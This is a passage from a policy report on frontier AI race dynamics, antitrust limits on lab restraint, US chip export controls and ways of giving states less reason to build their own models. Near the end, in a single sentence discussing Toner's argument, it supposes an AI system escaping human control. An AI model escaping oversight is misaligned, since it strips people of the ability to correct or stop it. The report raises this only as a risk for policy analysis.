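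Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a figure of 0.8 at one can't be compared with 0.8 at another. Kaplan wants evaluators inside the laboratories to help with checking, while the two OpenAI essays name no outside verifier. Both companies accept the principle of limits that depend on safeguards, but they have yet to agree on a number. Judging by the payoff table, a limit nobody can verify would probably be hard to keep.

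Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a laboratory start by publishing the name of the person who can stop a training run or release, and reporting how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. It could do this alone without revealing anything useful to competitors. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its compute. Such disclosures would make a broken promise visible sooner, but would not themselves slow anyone down or hold anything back.

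### Courts, voters and investors

Antitrust law is an obstacle to any explicit agreement to hold back. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer, because customers then pay for a worse product than competition would have produced.

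A company that slows down by itself breaks no such rule, and neither do several companies that reach the same decision independently. The subscribers must prove an agreement from essays and posts, which is difficult. If they can, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and they settled. The carmakers' delay harmed the public, which shows why courts distrust such agreements.

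Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The law may already be shaping the proposals. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which laboratories could "individually" adopt common limits. Although separate promises are easier to abandon than a contract, they are also easier to defend in court.

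Public opinion favours restraint. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But people who think AI is moving too fast may still choose the best chatbot, and a laboratory sees the effect of that choice at once. The president can also ignore the polls. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China.

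Employees have more direct influence than voters, because laboratories can't easily replace them. Researchers at several companies, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Gao compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who tests for flaws in Anthropic's alignment work, stayed at the company, although he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Researchers who leave in protest may join a competitor, or someone less worried may take their place, so resignations could make a laboratory less cautious.

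Investors mostly push for speed. The Information estimated that Anthropic entered into compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A long pause would leave it paying for chips while its revenue growth slowed. But investors also dislike accidents, particularly before a share sale. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customer ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to persuade Wall Street that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. A short pause after an incident can serve both aims, but a pause long enough for competitors to overtake the company would be much harder to explain to shareholders.

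## What this implies for policies that rely on hardware barriers

A laboratory that pauses for long may lose its lead, and Americans who want a slower pace worry most about losing it to China. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Anthropic and its allies in Washington reason that if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. People who ask American laboratories to hold back therefore often want tighter hardware barriers against Chinese ones.

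As the Norland example showed, a hardware barrier has no effect on an actor that was not going to build frontier AI. If anyone could order a million chips tomorrow, Legora would still buy its models and Switzerland would probably still train small ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot would behave very differently. A barrier's effect depends mostly on whom it constrains and how long it lasts.

### Where a barrier can go

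A government can start by restricting the machines that make chips. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with very short-wavelength light, and only ASML sells the equipment. A chipmaker without it can use older machines, but it needs more steps to make each chip and has to throw more chips away. A factory that doesn't get a machine this year makes fewer good chips for many years, so this barrier takes effect slowly and lasts a long time.

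Controls on the chips themselves work faster. American law restricts any chip above a set level of performance, including many made abroad with American technology. Officials can also refuse to license chips for a particular country or data centre. The last gap is cloud access, because a customer who rents computing never handles a chip. A ban on shipping chips to China did not by itself stop a Chinese company from training a model on the same chips in Malaysia.

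*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that hardware controls depend on officials being able to tell who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a dealer diverts it through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equal computing power elsewhere or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities.

Software is even harder to control than hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the United States once treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but academics and open-source programmers spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on digital goods have generally been far less effective than controls on physical ones. This is the main reason for concentrating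 on hardware, and also the main limit on hardware barriers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that such barriers may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

### American controls at the end of 2026

Before October 2022, the United States restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, notably Huawei. That month it limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China as a whole, and it tightened those rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing and controlled some model weights (a model's trained parameters). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS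 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Washington relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip on 15 January 2026, when officials began reviewing sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The seller had to have the chips tested in the United States, pay a 25% tariff and ship no more than half as many to China as it sold at home, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*. In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

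By then Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The biggest tightening came the same week, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule on remote access that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written (BIS 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provided such computing have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,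 Brazil and Thailand, because dealers there might pass the chips on.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At a third of their rated speed, 750 of them would need

5 × 10^26 / (750 × 10^15 × 1/3) ≈ 2 × 10^9 seconds,

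or about 63 years, to train a model the size of Grok 4. A model the size of the Swiss Apertus would take about nine months. The rule therefore stops Chinese companies from renting a frontier training run but leaves them room for small models and experiments. Officials add up data centres that work as a linked whole, though a company could still rent a little from each of many unconnected ones.

Enforcement has depended heavily on politics. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. The department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its blacklist on 23 November, after leaks had made the case a scandal. Rhodium Group expects American policy to keep wavering, partly because Washington fears Chinese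 retaliation.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Nobody can say how much of this delay comes from the controls, because we can't observe how Chinese laboratories would have done if they could buy chips freely. Chan told Congress that these laboratories lack both chips and capital. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

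AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* offers a rough way to separate the effect of export controls from that of smaller budgets. It tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. Together these figures imply that American companies got about 6.4 times as much new computing (4 × 1.6). With the same budgets and no controls, they would still have got about four times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gap and the controls for about one quarter.

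That split probably understates the effect of the controls, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. David Feith, who argues for tight controls in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named access to advanced chips as their main constraint. They may say this partly to win state support. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of chips, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, which summarises a press report, though a company with a popular model can run short of chips anywhere.

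Chinese developers have also found ways round the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits. DeepSeek also learned to get more out of each chip, and it would keep that gain if the controls ended.

The push towards home-made chips is easier to see than the delay. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Its share was 34% in the first half of 2026, against 28% for Huawei, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia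 shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes the fall to both American restrictions and Beijing's promotion of local suppliers.

Chip counts overstate Huawei's share of China's computing power. IDC's figures imply that China bought about two million AI chips in those six months, some 560,000 of them from Huawei. But Feith puts Huawei's output for all of 2026 at the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a recent and much stronger chip, compared with rival production of about 6.89 million. If Huawei's output is steady through the year, it takes between seven and eighteen of its chips to match one B300. Equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) traces to the controls, help explain this gap. Li (2026) reports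 that Chinese suppliers had passed half of their home market by July, but that Nvidia still led in frontier training.

China set targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015, seven years before the US controls, and kept to them when Washington offered the H200. The controls mainly changed what Chinese customers bought. Companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy from Huawei, and their orders paid for its improvement. Huawei's own executives have acknowledged the part American policy played, according to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Critics go further and conclude that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent.

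Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington would also stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
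|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production would grow at the same speed either way, the stricter policy leaves a larger gap in both columns. If strict controls make it grow faster, as Huang and others argue, the choice is between the bottom right and the top left of the table, which are both 5. The value of strict controls therefore depends on whether Beijing is pursuing its own chips because of them. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that its leaders want their own chips whatever Washington does, which favours the stricter policy.

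### Why a barrier wears out

Hardware barriers can weaken even when the rules stay the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, starts from much the same comparison of value and cost as the rule used here. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, copying it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Each fall in cost makes the capability worth acquiring for more actors. The authorities are willing to tolerate only some of them, so they must watch or stop a growing number, and may eventually be unable to keep up.

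In a hypothetical example, ten actors are willing to pay for a dangerous capability today, and the number doubles each year as the cost halves. Inspectors can watch 80 actors, so they can keep up for three years. A control that quadruples the cost cuts the starting number to 2.5 on average, which lets the inspectors keep up for five years. If a cheaper method, such as chips that report their own location, then lets the same staff watch 320 actors, they gain two more years. This fits Sytsma's advice to invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

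Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A government that can't stop costs from falling may therefore still prevent the collapse by preventing one of the other conditions. Export controls and cloud rules matter for actors who would find acquisition barely worthwhile without them, and they delay acquisition only for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to guard the inputs that turn a capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have become common.

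### How much time a barrier buys

The rule "build if v is greater than C" gives a simple estimate of the time. The figures that follow are invented. Copying a certain model costs 240 today, in any unit, and the cost halves every year. An actor for whom v is 30 builds when the cost has fallen to an eighth, which takes three years. If a control multiplies the cost by k and everything that happens because of it multiplies v by m, the extra delay in years is

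D = log₂(k / m).

| Policy | Cost today | v | Years until the actor builds | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 30 | 3 | – |
| Control quadruples the cost | 960 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| The same control also doubles v | 960 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| No control, but other measures cut v to a quarter | 240 | 7.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Control and the cut in v together | 960 | 7.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Control adds only 60% to the cost but doubles v | 384 | 60 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

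A control can double v if the target concludes that it can't rely on foreign suppliers, because buying then becomes much less valuable to it. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* finds that fear of depending on others for AI is already pushing a growing number of countries to look for alternatives, even ones that perform less well. In the last row of the table, this reaction outweighs the control's direct effect, and the target builds sooner than it would have without the control.

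The AI Futures Project's estimate gives us a rough real figure for the formula. Hardware made up 47–67% of development costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study, so computing that costs 60% more raises the total by 28–40%. If the cost of copying a model halves every year, that increase gains four to six months. Any reaction that raised v by more than 40% would cancel the gain. In the Norland example, v rose by two thirds when a supplier became unreliable.

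The formula also shows that hardware controls can only delay building while costs are falling, because the cost will eventually drop below any positive v, however high a control pushes it. Demand-side measures can remove the reason to build. If buying access becomes as good as owning a model, v falls to zero or less, and the actor won't build at any price. These measures seldom get that far, but when they do, the effect lasts for as long as buying access remains as good as owning.

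None of this applies to actors who want to lead, because the cost of leading rises. If that cost doubles every year while an actor's v stays the same, the actor will eventually drop out, and a control that quadruples its cost makes it drop out two years earlier. It then stays out unless its v rises faster than the cost. A chip control that only delays followers may therefore keep a would-be leader out permanently.

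### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when a good gaming chip can do it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring mines and enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

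Uranium enrichment also got much cheaper, as Kemp's centrifuge record shows, but that took decades, and every new bomb still needed its own uranium and its own plant. An AI model can be copied with a file transfer. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Nobody has to smuggle these open-weight models, because their developers publish them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control once the weights are public, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

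A deeper difference between nuclear technology and AI is how easily civilian use can be separated from military use. A reactor runs on uranium far below weapons grade, so inspectors can allow reactor fuel and forbid weapons-grade uranium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the same AI models, training methods and hardware serve both purposes, and that a ban on military AI alone would be extremely hard to apply. It also finds that leading in AI brings prestige, whereas having nuclear weapons eventually brought disgrace, and that AI has no close substitute for economic or military purposes.

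The owner of an AI model can sell its benefits to anyone with a credit card, whereas a country with nuclear weapons can offer others only a promise of protection. A government that wants AI for its hospitals can rent it, so it is easier to satisfy than one that wanted a bomb for its army. The harder cases are governments that want AI for their armies and buyers who fear that the seller will cut them off.

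### The case for hardware first

Toner wrote against the position of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep catastrophic AI capabilities from terrorists and other malicious actors. She describes a plan in which governments track where advanced chips are, developers lock up the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards make models less likely to help with attacks. These measures depend on one another, since a thief who copies the weights doesn't need the chips that trained them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address rivalry between great powers separately, through a threat to sabotage any state's attempt to seize a monopoly.

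Hardware barriers have several advantages. Officials can count chips without having to guess what the buyer wants, and the evidence on governments, companies and laboratories shows how hard that is to guess. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, and the clusters that train frontier models use enough electricity to attract attention. Barriers can also apply to terrorist groups, which are unlikely to respond to incentives for restraint because they have no finance ministry to persuade and no reputation to lose. Toner herself thinks controls can realistically limit how many actors can build world-class clusters, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

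Time may also matter far more than it did in the nuclear case. If AI systems soon build their own successors, a lead of a few months at the right moment might decide who controls the technology, and even the four to six months estimated above could justify a large effort. This depends on progress speeding up suddenly, and Rhodium Group treats whether that will happen as the unsettled question of the whole American debate. If progress speeds up gradually, the same months matter much less.

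The most vocal participants on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Anthropic wants tighter limits on Chinese access to computing, which would also weaken its competitors. Nvidia argues against those limits and would sell more chips without them.

### The case for using the time to adapt

Toner accepts that terrorists may one day use AI to attack power grids or build biological weapons. But she rejects the idea that anyone can permanently stop the capability from spreading, and thinks a serious attempt would need ever more intrusive surveillance. In her view, governments should prepare during the period between the first dangerous model and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure and build the best models into defensive software. In biology, they could check who orders synthetic DNA,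 stockpile protective equipment, and pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

Open-weight models have recently lagged the strongest models by four months on average, which is far too short a time to develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner argues that the time to prepare begins earlier, as soon as somebody can clearly forecast that a capability is coming. Trials that measure how much models help novices with biology can give such a warning before any model becomes dangerous. Toner and the supporters of hardware barriers agree that keeping the strongest models private for a time gives defenders longer to prepare. Sytsma's advice to guard scarce inputs would also help, since an attacker with a free model still has to buy DNA from someone.

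She concedes that adaptation may not be enough if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive together. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. Better locks and vaccines do much less against an AI system that escapes human control, and she is less hopeful about that risk.

### Giving actors less reason to build

Demand-side measures try to lower v. Assured access is the best developed, at least on paper. The United States has a programme for exporting American AI to its partners, but Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should run it as economic statecraft, not merely approve deals that companies would make anyway. This fits the rule, because a deal that would have happened regardless leaves A unchanged. Access becomes more valuable only if the buyer gains some protection it lacked, such as a treaty,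 compensation for an interruption, or a copy of the model on its own soil.

Partial protection would be enough. Norland would build once its supplier became unreliable, because the value of its access, A, fell from 100 to 70. A guarantee that restored half of the loss would raise A to 85 and lower v to 60, which is no more than the cost of building, so Norland would stay a customer. Like an export ban, the guarantee would keep Norland from building, but it would also bring in fees.

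Sharing benefits follows the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let states without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear technology. An AI version could give poorer members discounted access to a frontier project or a share of its income. This would suit governments that mainly want growth, but would do little for those that want military independence.

Between rivals, restraint has to be mutual. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should offer a deal that slows both sides and be ready to restrict trade if Beijing refuses. In the rule, the threat raises P, and a slower American programme lowers O because China then has less to fear from falling behind. The threat works only if Beijing also believes that it will end when China complies, which South Africa's leaders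 did not believe about sanctions.

Norms are the least expensive measure and currently the weakest. The announcement of the remote-access rule called the chips "super intelligence" technology and praised American leadership in it. Such praise makes it harder to give the technology a bad reputation, as does President Trump's refusal to slow AI development.

### Cost, checking and conflict

A guarantee of access costs the supplier money only if it has to pay out. But the supplier loses leverage immediately, because a government that has promised never to cut off a customer can't threaten to do so. Washington has used the threat of withdrawal to stop allies' nuclear weapons programmes, and it may want to keep the same power over AI. But a supplier that can still cut customers off offers them little assurance, as customers learned from the suspension of June 2026.

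Hardware is also the best tool for checking that a state which accepted benefits isn't secretly training its own model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes tracking AI chips in the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Its rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about the same as or less than those states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. This assumes that the rules cover only very large training runs in data centres and that ordinary chips can't be used to evade them. If ordinary chips become sufficient to copy frontier models, tracking will miss the training runs that matter. A demand-side agreement therefore needs some control over chips, and it can last only as long as training at the forbidden level takes many of them.

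The measures also conflict with one another. A copy of the model on the customer's soil makes access dependable, but gives thieves another place to steal the weights. The licence rule for Brazil, Singapore and the other three countries exempts projects for companies with American headquarters, so an American cloud company can build in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian competitor needs. This keeps chips under American oversight, but it also puts the companies of five middle powers at a disadvantage, which raises those countries' v. Satellite navigation suggests where that can lead. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems instead of depending on the American one, and *Sovereign by necessity?* considers the parallel with frontier AI close. Sagan warned of a similar conflict between nuclear guarantees and the norm against nuclear weapons.

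Some of these conflicts are avoidable. A control that names a few countries and companies alarms fewer others than one that covers whole regions, and governments can pair the restriction with an offer of guaranteed access. The AI Diffusion Rule applied to most of the world, and allies were among those who protested. But narrow controls let smugglers operate through the countries left out, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

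### Actors who want it whatever is offered

Some actors value frontier AI so highly that nothing on offer brings v below C. If v is ten times C, cutting v to a quarter still leaves it at two and a half times C. China's government may be in this position over the long run, and the leading laboratories clearly are. Few if any great powers have given up a powerful weapon without having another to take its place. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it already had thousands of nuclear weapons.

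Against an actor determined to build frontier AI, a hardware barrier may be the only peaceful measure that has any effect. It gains time but doesn't change the actor's mind, and may even strengthen its resolve. If the United States offered China assured access, the offer would be worth little, because Beijing would expect Washington to withdraw it in a crisis, when access would matter most.

Demand-side measures still help indirectly by reducing the number of determined actors. If Japan, Brazil and the European Union have reliable access to frontier AI and don't want to build it, inspectors can focus on the few who do, and those few will have fewer partners willing to resell chips or host data centres. In the earlier illustration, where inspectors could watch 80 actors, an offer that satisfied half of the others would give inspectors another year. If the satisfied governments also paid for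 their access, the offer would cost much less than doubling the number of inspectors.
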